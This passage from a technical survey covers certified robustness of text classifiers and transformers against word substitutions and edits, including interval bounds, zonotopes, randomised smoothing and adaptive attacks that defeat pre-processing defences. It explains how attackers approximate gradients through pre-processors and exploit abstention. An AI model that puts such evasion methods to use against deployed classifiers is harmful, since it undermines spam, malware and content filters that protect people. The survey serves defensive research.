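Abad Rocamora and colleagues find $G$ by calculating a constant for each layer and multiplying the constants together. The middle layers handle sequences of vectors, for which the Levenshtein distance has no meaning, so they use a related measure in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing one adds the distance between old and new. By this measure, one edit changes the input by at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors,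 whichever is greater. ReLU never enlarges a change. A convolution over ten neighbouring characters passes each character on to ten outputs, each time through a different weight matrix, so it multiplies a change by at most the sum of the sizes of the ten matrices.

Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large. In one test on SST-2, a network with 87.2% clean accuracy had a $G$ of 129.1. A review needed a margin above 129 to be certified against a single edit, and none had one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the layer's own constant throughout training, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. This lowered clean accuracy to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% of a classifier that gives every review the same label, and 7.2% of the reviews were certified. Adding a penalty on $G$ to the loss did not help, because the networks either remained impossible to certify or gave nearly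 the same answer to every review.

In the main experiments, the team tested networks with $G$ held at 1 on four datasets. One of them, Fake-News, contains news articles to classify as genuine or fake. The length of a vector can be measured in several ways, and each row of the table uses the one that gave LipsLev its highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Texts | Clean (%) | One edit, exact (%) | One edit, IBP (%) | One edit, LipsLev (%) | Two edits, attacked (%) | Two edits, LipsLev (%) |
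|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

LipsLev gives a proof quickly. It took about 0.01 seconds for a news item from AG's News, whereas testing all the item's one-edit versions, which can number 85,686, took 29 seconds on average. To make IBP work with insertions, the team first had to run part of the network on every one of these versions, which takes as long as the exhaustive test and gives a worse answer. For a single edit, a defender who can spare half a minute should therefore test every version. For two edits, the exhaustive test ran out of time, and LipsLev was the only method left.

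These certificates are weak except on Fake-News, where the comparison used only 50 articles. LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the AG's News items that were robust to one edit, and more than half of the robust reviews in SST-2 and IMDB. Longer texts were more likely to be certified, perhaps because one character matters less in them. In AG's News, the certified items averaged 259 characters and the others 228.

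Abad Rocamora and colleagues see three obstacles to extending the method to transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Transformers do poorly when their input is single characters. If a tokeniser groups the characters first, inserting one letter can change how the tokeniser splits a word, and LipsLev has no Lipschitz constant for that step. Finally, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its inputs by one another, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the other inputs grow.

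### The Growth Bound Matrix

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, return to word substitutions and bound the network's sensitivity to each input number separately. For a function $F$ with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F_i$, a *Growth Bound Matrix* $\mathcal M$ holds a ceiling on every slope:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le\mathcal M_{ij}\quad\text{for all } x.$$

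They prove that if a substitution changes the inputs by $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$, output $i$ changes by at most

$$\sum_j\mathcal M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

If the ceilings for two inputs are 0.5 and 2, and a synonym changes these inputs by 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes by at most $0.5\times0.2+2\times0.1=0.3$. The formula is the same as IBP's radius for a linear layer, except that the steepest possible slope replaces the fixed weight. During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the ceilings to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive. For a convolutional network on IMDB, this sum fell from 10,475 to 4,010.

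The inequality could in principle supply certificates, but the LSTM formula covers only one update of the state, so a proof about a whole review would have to chain hundreds of these bounds. The reported results cover only accuracy under attack. The table shows those for the convolutional network on IMDB, with each attack taking its substitutes from a different source.

| Training | Clean (%) | PWWS (%) | Genetic (%) | Particle swarm (%) |
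|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| On the interval bound | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

Bouri and Saoud describe the method as reaching 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval training, but both figures are for a bidirectional LSTM under the particle swarm attack. The same network scored only 76.8% under PWWS, and a certified accuracy would not depend on the attack used. The method should therefore count as an improvement in measured robustness, not as a guarantee. It is still attractive, because the convolutional network did at least as well as with interval training under all three attacks and lost no clean accuracy. Training the LSTM took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

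*S-GBT*, a 2026 successor that Bouri and Saoud also worked on, bounds how quickly the slopes themselves change. Its bound on how far the output can move has one term proportional to the size of the substitution and another proportional to its square. The paper reports "certified robust accuracy" up to 23.4% higher than earlier methods, but given how the 2025 paper used that phrase, this figure should not count as proved unless the certificates behind it are clear.

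### Why intervals fail on transformers

A transformer layer computes three lists of numbers at every position, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. It multiplies each query by all the keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. If one word changes, its query, key and value change together. IBP treats them as independent when it multiplies the query and key intervals, and again when it multiplies the weight and value intervals. After one layer, the uncertainty has spread from the changed word to every other position.

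Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the result in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Their attacker can move a word's vector by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction, instead of picking from a list of synonyms. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which the label provably stays the same. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that flips the label, which gives an upper limit on the true radius. The table shows averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words, with one word changed.

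| Layers | Radius from IBP | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to the nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word stayed about the same, so the deeper networks were not noticeably more fragile. But each added layer cut IBP's radius by a factor of 300 to 1,400. At that rate, the radius for the twelve-layer standard BERT model would be below $10^{-30}$, far too small to cover any synonym. Training on the bound would tighten the intervals, as it does for convolutional networks, but it would have to counteract their growth at every layer.

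### Linear functions in place of intervals

The much larger radii in the table come from *linear relaxation*. Instead of two numbers, Shi and colleagues keep two linear functions of the changed word's vector $x$ for every activation $z$:

$$a\cdot x+b\ \le\ z\ \le\ c\cdot x+d.$$

They convert the functions into numbers by finding their lowest and highest values over all permitted $x$. As long as two activations remain functions of the same $x$, contributions that cancel in the real network can also cancel in the bounds.

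The products in attention need a special rule, because the product of two linear functions is not linear. Suppose $u$ lies in $[\underline u,\overline u]$ and $v$ in $[\underline v,\overline v]$. Both $(u-\underline u)(v-\underline v)$ and $(u-\underline u)(\overline v-v)$ are products of numbers that cannot be negative. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\underline v\,u+\underline u\,v-\underline u\,\underline v\ \le\ uv\ \le\ \overline v\,u+\underline u\,v-\underline u\,\overline v,$$

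and both outer expressions are linear in $u$ and $v$.

Let $u=2+t$ and $v=2-t$, where $t$ lies between −1 and 1. The true product is $4-t^2$, which lies in $[3,4]$. IBP bounds both factors within $[1,3]$ and their product within $[1,9]$. The linear lower bound, $u+v-1$, equals 3 because $t$ cancels. The upper bound is $3u+v-3=5+2t$, which is at most 7. The resulting interval $[3,7]$ is half as wide as IBP's but four times as wide as the true one.

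To bound the softmax, Shi and colleagues enclose each exponential between two straight lines, add up these bounds, and treat division as multiplication by a reciprocal. The method produces a lower bound on the true label's lead over the other label, so it also gives a proof.

In a small one-word test on Yelp, tracing the bounds of every activation back through all layers to the input took about 140 seconds and gave a radius of 0.95. Working forwards from the input took 12 seconds but reduced the radius to 0.60. Shi and colleagues' method works forwards through the attention steps and backwards through the rest. It took 26 seconds and gave almost the same radius as tracing everything backwards.

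The linear bounds loosen with depth too. With one layer, the certified radius is about half the distance to the nearest harmful word, but with three layers it is only 7% of that distance. When two words change, the three-layer radius falls to 0.035, even for reviews of at most 16 words. A radius this small protects only against substitutes with almost the same vector as the original word. The networks were also tiny, with at most three layers and 256 numbers per position. Shi and colleagues removed part of a standard normalisation step because it loosened the bounds, and they left out BERT because the techniques of 2020 could not bound it tightly.

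### Zonotopes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, use a shape called a *zonotope* in their method, DeepT. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a zonotope consists of all the points that one can reach from a centre $c$ by moving along a fixed set of directions $g_1,\dots,g_n$, called generators, each by an amount between −1 and 1:

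$$\{\,c+e_1g_1+\dots+e_ng_n:\ -1\le e_i\le1\,\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose generators run parallel to the axes. When a linear layer rotates a box, the generators rotate with it, so the tilted shape doesn't have to be enclosed in a larger box and there is no wrapping effect. The zonotope also preserves the relationship between activations that depend on the same $e_i$.

Other layers still introduce errors. Krukowski and colleagues, who use an equivalent representation, replace ReLU with a linear function when its input may be either positive or negative, and add a generator to cover the largest possible error, so the number of generators can grow from layer to layer. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes two refinements from work of this kind. One reduces the number of generators to save time, and the other uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1.

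DeepT adapts the zonotope to perturbations of limited total length, such as those Shi and colleagues studied. The abstract of *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. It also claims the first certificates for transformers against an attacker who can replace every word in a long sequence with any of its synonyms. These certificates are proofs, and the attack they cover is much closer to the setting of Jia and colleagues than a shift of one or two vectors is.

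Bonaert and colleagues report that testing every combination of synonyms for the same sequences would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT. That modest difference implies that the sequences DeepT certified had far fewer permitted versions than a typical IMDB review, which has far too many to test at all.

### Certificates for language models in 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which works on tighter linear bounds for the products in attention, still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage. Depth remains a problem even for models with a few layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a network's inner workings from one input to all nearby inputs. On a four-layer transformer with synthetic data, passing a zonotope-like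 shape through the network layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3, the last layer (counting from 0).

The paper avoids this collapse by approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function around the original input. But it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, and the error could be larger elsewhere, so the results are not strict proofs.

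Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates deterministic certificates for GPT-2 small, a trained language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. A *head* is one set of queries, keys and values. Each certificate gives an upper bound on how far a single head's output can move in a chosen direction, for example towards one predicted word and away from another, when the vectors that the head reads change slightly. It does not cover the model's final answer, which would require combining all 144 heads with the other layers between them.

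Ataei traces the difficulty to the multiplication of queries and keys, not to the softmax. If all the vectors can vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. If the attacker instead chooses each token from a list, as in synonym substitution, the exact worst case for one head is easy to compute. This helps mainly in the first layer, because later layers receive vectors that already mix several words, and a list of choices for each position no longer describes their inputs.

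The new certificates also have a limit on their error. When the permitted change shrinks tenfold, the error shrinks about a hundredfold, while the head's true movement typically shrinks only about tenfold. Without such a limit, it is unclear whether a certificate failed because of the model or because of the bound. On every head of GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than those from CROWN, a form of linear relaxation that Shi and colleagues had adapted for transformers, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN loses precision because it adds up the worst errors of the separate operations, although no single input may cause all of them at once.

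*CluCERT* (2025) and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) use a different method to certify the answers of a complete large language model. Both classify many randomly reduced copies of a text, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability. The 2026 paper also claims that a deterministic language model has no certified robustness against changed tokens.

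Its argument does not support such a broad claim. The paper's bound relies on the chance that a random selection of tokens misses the altered ones. When a model reads every token, this chance is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, but other proofs may still work. For example, BERT with the typo encoder of Jones and colleagues is deterministic, yet its robust accuracy can be calculated exactly.

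## Certificates from votes over randomly altered inputs

A pre-processor that alters texts at random can come with a proof that no permitted edit will change the label. In *randomised smoothing*, the defender makes many randomly altered copies of each incoming text, classifies them and returns the label with the most votes. The masking system of Li and colleagues works in much the same way, but they measured only its accuracy under attack. To certify a label, the defender must also show that an attacker's edits can shift only a limited share of the votes, and that the label's lead is too large for such a shift to overturn.

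The proof uses only the classifier's answers, so the defender can ignore how the network works inside. This matters for transformers such as BERT, where interval bounds become useless after a few layers.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied randomised smoothing to word substitutions. The attacker may replace every word in a text with any of that word's listed synonyms. The defender has a separate list of replacements for each word, called its *pool*, which is usually larger than the synonym list. To make a copy, the defender replaces every word with a random member of its pool, which may be the word itself.

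Suppose the attacker changes "film" to "movie". Each word has a pool of 100 words, and the two pools share 95 of them. A random draw from either pool gives a shared word 95% of the time, and each shared word is equally likely in both cases. The swap therefore affects only the other 5% of draws, so it can change at most 5% of the votes.

Let $P(w)$ be the pool of the word $w$ and $S(w)$ its synonyms. The *overlap* of $w$ is the shared fraction for the synonym that suits the attacker best:

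$$o(w)=\min_{w'\in S(w)}\frac{|P(w)\cap P(w')|}{|P(w)|}.$$

The defender draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. Let $g_c(x)$ be the share of votes for label $c$ over all possible copies of the text $x$. For every text $\tilde x$ that the attacker can make from $x$,

$$|g_c(\tilde x)-g_c(x)|\le q,\qquad q=1-\prod_i o(x_i),$$

provided that the pools of synonyms are equally large. The attacker can at worst take a share $q$ from the true label $y$ and give it all to the runner-up $c$. The text is therefore certified if

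$$g_y(x)-g_c(x)>2q.$$

If a text has five changeable words with an overlap of 0.95 each, $q$ is $1-0.95^5\approx0.226$, and the winner must lead by more than 0.452. With two labels, the winner therefore needs more than 72.6% of the votes. Ten such words raise the required lead to 0.803, or just over 90% of the votes. With 14, the required lead exceeds 1, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.

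Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the tightest possible using the vote shares alone. For any shares of the winner and the runner-up, there is a classifier with those shares for which the worst attack does exactly as much damage as the bound allows.

### How the pools are built

An average IMDB review has over 200 words, and far more than 14 of them may have synonyms. Long reviews can get certificates only because many words have an overlap of exactly 1.

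This follows from how Ye and colleagues build the pools. For each word, they collect all the words connected to it by chains of synonyms. If this group has fewer than $K$ words (100 by default), every word in it gets the whole group as its pool, so swapping one for another has no effect on the votes. The connected component encodings of Jones and colleagues give the same protection against typos, but replace a word with a fixed code instead of a random member of its group.

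A larger group may link "good" to "bad" through a chain of synonyms, so each word gets its own pool, made up of the $K$ group members with the most similar vectors. "Good" and "decent" can share most of their pools, as can "decent" and "mediocre", while "good" and "bad" may share very little. Each swap along the chain can therefore change only a limited share of the votes, whereas synonym encoding has to separate two neighbouring words somewhere in the chain.

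The value of $K$ determines how much the copies differ from the original. The table shows accuracy on IMDB with a convolutional network.

| $K$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Small pools of synonyms keep the altered copies close to the original, but the pools overlap too little to produce many certificates. With pools of up to 1,000 words, certificates can cover nearly all of the smoothed network's correct answers, but the replacements are so loosely related to the original words that the network often gets the label wrong.

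### Certified accuracy with BERT

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of 1,250 randomly selected IMDB reviews with BERT as the classifier. They trained only BERT's top layer, using randomly altered text. Undefended BERT was 91% accurate on clean text but 20.1% accurate under the TextFooler attack.

Most of the gain came from the stronger classifier. With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of the reviews, compared with 79.74% for the interval training of Jia and colleagues. This 1.4-point lead is small because, on a test of this size, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.1 points.

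Jia and colleagues themselves reported 74.2% for their convolutional network, but that figure and the 79.74% come from different perturbation sets. Ye and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while Jia and colleagues used their filtered lists of up to eight neighbours. The 87.35% is therefore comparable with the 79.74%, but not with the 74.2%.

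The method did much worse on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where SAFER certified 24.92% and interval training certified 14.00%. A classifier that always gave the most common label would be correct and certified on at least 20%, so SAFER was at most five percentage points better than this baseline, and interval training was worse.

### Random deletion

SAFER's certificate does not apply if an attacker inserts a word or uses one that is not on the list. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, removed both restrictions by deleting parts of the input at random. They tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a sequence of bytes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the certificate to more than two labels and applied it to text. (The lead author of both is Zhuoqun Huang. The simplex method of 2019 is by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues.)

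The defender deletes each word independently with probability $p$, typically 0.9, and classifies what remains. Suppose an attacker turns "a dull film" into "a rather dull film". Whenever the defender's random deletion removes "rather", the rest of the text is the original, with the same chances of losing each word. The insertion therefore has no effect on a fraction $p$ of the copies. The other kinds of edit work similarly:

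- If the attacker inserts $r$ words, the defender removes them all with probability $p^r$.
- If the attacker replaces $r$ words, the defender would have removed all the originals with probability $p^r$, and removes all the replacements with the same probability.
- If the attacker deletes $r$ words, the defender would have removed them anyway with probability $p^r$.

In each case, the copies of the original and the altered text can differ only in the remaining fraction, so no vote share can change by more than

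$$1-p^r.$$

With $p=0.9$ and three edits, this is 0.271. The winning label then needs a lead of at least 0.542, or about 77% of the votes when there are two labels.

An attacker may also mix the three kinds of edit. To cover this case, the proof in *RS-Del* uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. If the defender deletes every token outside this series, the two texts become identical. With $r$ edits, at most $r$ tokens of each text lie outside it, so the bound still holds.

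The defender only deletes, although the attacker may also insert and replace. This works because the random step only has to give similar texts similar sets of copies; it doesn't have to imitate the attack. Deletion also shortens the texts, which makes classification faster.

If the winner's share is $\mu_1$ and the runner-up's is $\mu_2$, the certified radius is

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\big(1-\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)\big)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor.$$

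Suppose the labels get 88% and 12% of the votes, and $p$ is 0.9. The lead is 0.76, and the formula gives 4.5, which rounds down to four edits.

An edit here means any change to one word, where a word is anything between two spaces. Misspelling a word counts as one edit however many letters change, whereas LipsLev counts each character edit. A typo that splits a word with a space counts as two edits.

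The defender can also use the certificate on texts that may already contain an attack. In an example from the CERT-ED paper, the CLARE attack had inserted two words into a spam email. The smoothed classifier labelled the altered email as spam with a radius of three edits, so it would have given the original the same label. The radius shows that an attack of up to three edits did not cause the label, but the label may still be wrong.

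### How large the radii are

The lead cannot exceed 1, so a certificate for $r$ edits requires $p^r > 1/2$. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius is therefore at most 3 edits when the defender deletes 80% of the words, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. If the defender deletes only half the words, no text can be certified against even one edit.

To test CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words. They used the usual news topics and film reviews, the SpamAssassin email collection, and LUN and SatNews, two sets of articles for detecting unreliable news.

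| Texts | Average words | No deletion, clean (%) | 90% deleted, clean (%) | 90% deleted, median radius | 99% deleted, clean (%) | 99% deleted, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 3 | 25.1 | 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 68.0 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 84.2 | 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 86.9 | 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 5 | 85.8 | 16 |

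RoBERTa still recognised the topic of most news items from about four remaining words. With 99% deletion, an item kept less than half a word on average, and accuracy fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four topics.

The emails and the LUN articles had a median radius of six edits, the maximum possible at 90% deletion. The vote on a typical text was therefore nearly unanimous, because almost any handful of its words was enough to classify it. Film reviews are about as long as the emails but had a median radius of only two and lost five points of clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a single word, such as "not", can decide the sentiment.

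A large certified radius is not always desirable. The RS-Del paper notes that two sentences can be one edit apart and have opposite meanings, such as when "loves" becomes "hates". If a classifier is certified for one edit on either sentence, it must give both the same label and get one wrong. Synonym lists are meant to prevent this. SAFER's certificate covers an attacker who may replace every word with a listed synonym, while CERT-ED's covers any change to a few words, so neither guarantee implies the other.

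The attacks in the CERT-ED experiments could change any number of words, so they often went beyond the certified radius. With 90% deletion, accuracy under TextFooler was 54.0% on film reviews, compared with 8.0% without a defence. On emails it was 95.5%, compared with 36.2%. These figures may be too favourable, because Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as failed. On SatNews, every run of CLARE against the smoothed classifier ran out of time, so the classifier's 93.2% accuracy under that attack is its clean accuracy.

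A file contains far more bytes than a review contains words, so the defender can delete a much larger share. In their malware experiments, Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of the bytes. Clean accuracy on one dataset was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without deletion. The median radius was 137 bytes, and the maximum possible at this deletion rate is 138, so the deletion rate was almost the only limit on the radius.

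They also raised the maximum radius for malicious files by changing how many votes a label needs. Malware authors want their files to pass as harmless, but hardly anyone wants a harmless file to be flagged. The defender can therefore flag a file when only a small minority of its copies look malicious, so an attacker must change nearly all the votes. With a threshold this low, the median radius rose to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy, which implies that about 5% of the votes were enough to flag a file. A spam filter could use the same approach, since spammers also want only their own messages to be misclassified.

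### Masking words and moving vectors

Randomised smoothing can also hide words instead of deleting them. RanMASK, a 2023 method by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask. If the masks cover every word that the attacker replaced, the masked copy is the same as one made from the original text. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, because an inserted word moves all the later words along by one place and the masked copies no longer match.

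In the CERT-ED experiments, masking did better on the short news items. With 90% of the words hidden, it had 92.4% clean accuracy and a median radius of four, compared with 91.7% and three for deletion. Masks preserve the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words, which may help when only a few words are left. Deletion usually had higher clean accuracy on the longer texts. When RanMASK hid 95% of the words in film reviews, accuracy fell to 50%, perhaps because RoBERTa received over 200 masks per review.

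Text-CRS, a 2024 method by X. Zhang and colleagues, changes the order of the words and moves their vectors. It offers certificates against some substitutions, insertions and deletions. According to Huang and colleagues, these certificates do not provide a guarantee for edit distance, because they cover only some of the texts within a given number of edits. They calculate that the certified edit-distance radius is zero for any text longer than two words, and therefore left Text-CRS out of their comparison. Their objection does not invalidate the certificates for the narrower set of changes that Text-CRS covers.

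### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a review of 50 words keeps five and a review of 1,000 words keeps 100, which is far more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length $|x|$ of the text:

$$p(x)=\max\left(p_{\min},\ 1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

In one setting for film reviews, $p_{\min}$ was 0.9 and $k$ was 23. Reviews of up to 230 words lose 90% of their words on average, and longer ones keep about 23 words regardless of length. The average loss is therefore 95% for a 460-word review and 97.5% for a 920-word review, which raises the ceiling from 6 substitutions to 13 and 27, respectively.

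The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. This change is tiny, but it affects the probability of every copy. If the rate rises, copies that keep many words become rarer and copies that keep few become more common. In the worst case, all the votes for the true label come from the long copies.

The certificate assumes this worst case. It assigns the true label's votes to copies in order, starting with those whose probability shrinks most, until it has used up the label's vote share. The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. The program therefore only has to check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts (ten for three edits) rather than every altered text.

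A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it searches for the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a set minimum. The table compares both versions with CERT-ED at 90% deletion. Yelp here has five labels, and RoBERTa without deletion reached 69.3% on it.

| Texts | CERT-ED, clean (%) | CERT-ED, mean radius | AdaptDel, clean (%) | AdaptDel, mean radius | AdaptDel+, clean (%) | AdaptDel+, mean radius |
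|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6 | 0.75 | 57.0 | 0.99 | 56.2 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 2.35 | 88.0 | 2.86 | 88.1 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8 | 5.03 | 97.7 | 6.25 | 96.9 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2 | 4.94 | 97.9 | 5.65 | 95.1 | 10.69 |

(The corresponding table in the paper labels the IMDB results "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin results "Yelp". The names here follow the paper's separate table of deletion rates.)

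Varying the deletion rate with length increased the mean radius by 14% to 32%, with little loss of clean accuracy. The much larger radii of AdaptDel+ on emails and LUN come mostly from deleting more words. When Huang and colleagues raised $p_{\min}$ to 95%, plain AdaptDel had a mean radius of 11.58 on emails with 97.7% clean accuracy, and 9.64 on LUN with 96.2%. Searching for the best rate in each length group increased the mean radius by about one edit and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

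Huang and colleagues also report that AdaptDel certifies up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts than earlier methods, which corresponds to only four or five more edits. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, because the attacker can use any of about 50,000 words in any place.

### Sampling error and abstention

The vote shares in these proofs are averages over all possible copies, and there are too many copies to classify them all. A 20-word text with 100 possible replacements for each word has $10^{40}$ copies. The defender has to estimate the shares from a random sample, so the certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty.

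Ye and colleagues classified $n=5{,}000$ copies of each text. To allow for luck in the sample, they subtracted

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln m}{2n}}$$

from the measured lead, where $m$ is the number of labels and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error, set to 1%. For two labels, this comes to 0.046. In the example with five changeable words, the measured lead must therefore exceed 0.498 instead of 0.452. With only 100 copies, the allowance would be 0.326. Halving it takes four times as many copies.

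The 1% applies separately to each text that does not truly meet the condition. In the test with BERT, about 158 of the 1,250 reviews received no certificate, so the expected number of false certificates among the rest is at most one or two, too few to affect the result noticeably.

CERT-ED and AdaptDel use 1,000 copies to choose the label and a separate 4,000 to estimate the vote shares. The second sample is necessary because the chosen label may have won the first partly by luck, which would inflate its share. If a different label wins the second sample, the text gets a radius of zero. Huang and colleagues calculate exact limits for the shares, which are much tighter than those from the formula above when the vote is one-sided. If all 4,000 copies receive the same label, the exact limits reduce the lead by about 0.002, while the formula would reduce it by 0.043, both at 95% confidence.

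Testing a classifier on randomly altered texts can miss the rare version that an attacker would find. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it covers the worst case because the defender randomly alters the text after the attacker has chosen it. Whichever version the attacker submits, the overlap between its randomly altered copies and those of the original limits how much the vote can change.

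Sampling can also cause errors when the system is in use. The proof guarantees that the true label would still win a vote over all possible copies after an attack, but its lead may be very small. If the true label has 50.5% of those votes and its only rival has 49.5%, a sample of 1,000 copies gives the wrong winner more than a third of the time.

The procedure in *RS-Del* deals with this by *abstaining*, or returning no label, if the lower confidence limit for the winner's share is below the threshold, normally one half for two labels. Abstaining is different from giving a label with a radius of zero. A spam filter that abstains still has to deliver the email or hold it back, so if uncertain emails go to the inbox, an attacker may benefit from making the filter abstain.

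### Repairing the copies with a language model

A classifier trained on ordinary text does poorly when most of the words are missing. The methods above therefore train it on altered copies, but a language model could instead fill in the missing words before classification. This is called *self-denoising* when the same model fills in the words and then classifies the result.

The repair step does not weaken the proof, because the certificate treats everything after the random alteration as one classifier. Whenever the masks hide all the attacker's edits, the language model receives the same copy as it would have without the attack. If its repairs lead to more copies getting the correct label, that label's lead grows, and so does the certified radius. However, the model must work only from the altered copy, because if it also received the submitted text, the attacker's words could influence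 every repair.

The share of masked words still has to be large. If each word has a 30% chance of being masked, a single edit could change up to 70% of the votes, so no certificate is possible. A system that masks a few words and refills them may therefore work well against known attacks without guaranteeing anything. MaskPure and CluCERT combine random alterations with certificates.

The main obstacle is the number of model runs. With RoBERTa and 5,000 copies per text, Huang and colleagues needed two to five seconds per text for the deletion methods and nine to fifteen for RanMASK on an A100 data-centre GPU. A large language model that wrote out each repaired copy would take much longer. At one second per copy, certifying one text would take 83 minutes unless the defender processed many copies at once.

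## Attackers who know the defence or leave the certified set

Most pre-processors have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed. An attack can fail because the classifier is correct on every input in the perturbation set, or because the search missed the inputs that it gets wrong. The accuracy figure alone does not distinguish these cases. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem earlier, and much of what they learned applies to text.

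### Attacking the whole pipeline

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine image defences from a 2018 conference, all claimed by their designers to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on leaving the attacker with useless gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Several of the seven were pre-processors. Saving an image as a JPEG, for example, rounds its numbers, so the pipeline $f(g(x))$ has no useful gradient and an attack that follows gradients gets stuck. But a pre-processor that cleans an image leaves it nearly as it was, so $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the image $\hat x$ forwards through the real pipeline and, when calculating the gradient, act as if $g$ had done nothing:

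$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

Random pre-processors need a different remedy. If the defender applies a random change $t$ to each input, a gradient from one draw of $t$ may not help against the next draw. The attacker can average over several draws instead, because

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

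One defence switched off a network's activations at random. Attackers still got useful gradients by averaging over ten random draws at each step, and the network's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger of two attack sizes.

The table compares accuracy under the strongest attacks that the designers had tried with accuracy under the new ones.

| Image defence | Designers' attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
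|---|---|---|
| Dropping pixels or rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60 | 0 |
| Resizing and padding at random | 32.8 | 0 |
| Redrawing the image with a generative model | 46 | 9 |
| Coarser colour values plus adversarial training | 80 | 30 |

The designers of the random resizing had considered an attack on more of the possible sizes but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adding coarser colour values to adversarial training made the defence weaker, since adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy. The network with coarser colour values had been trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

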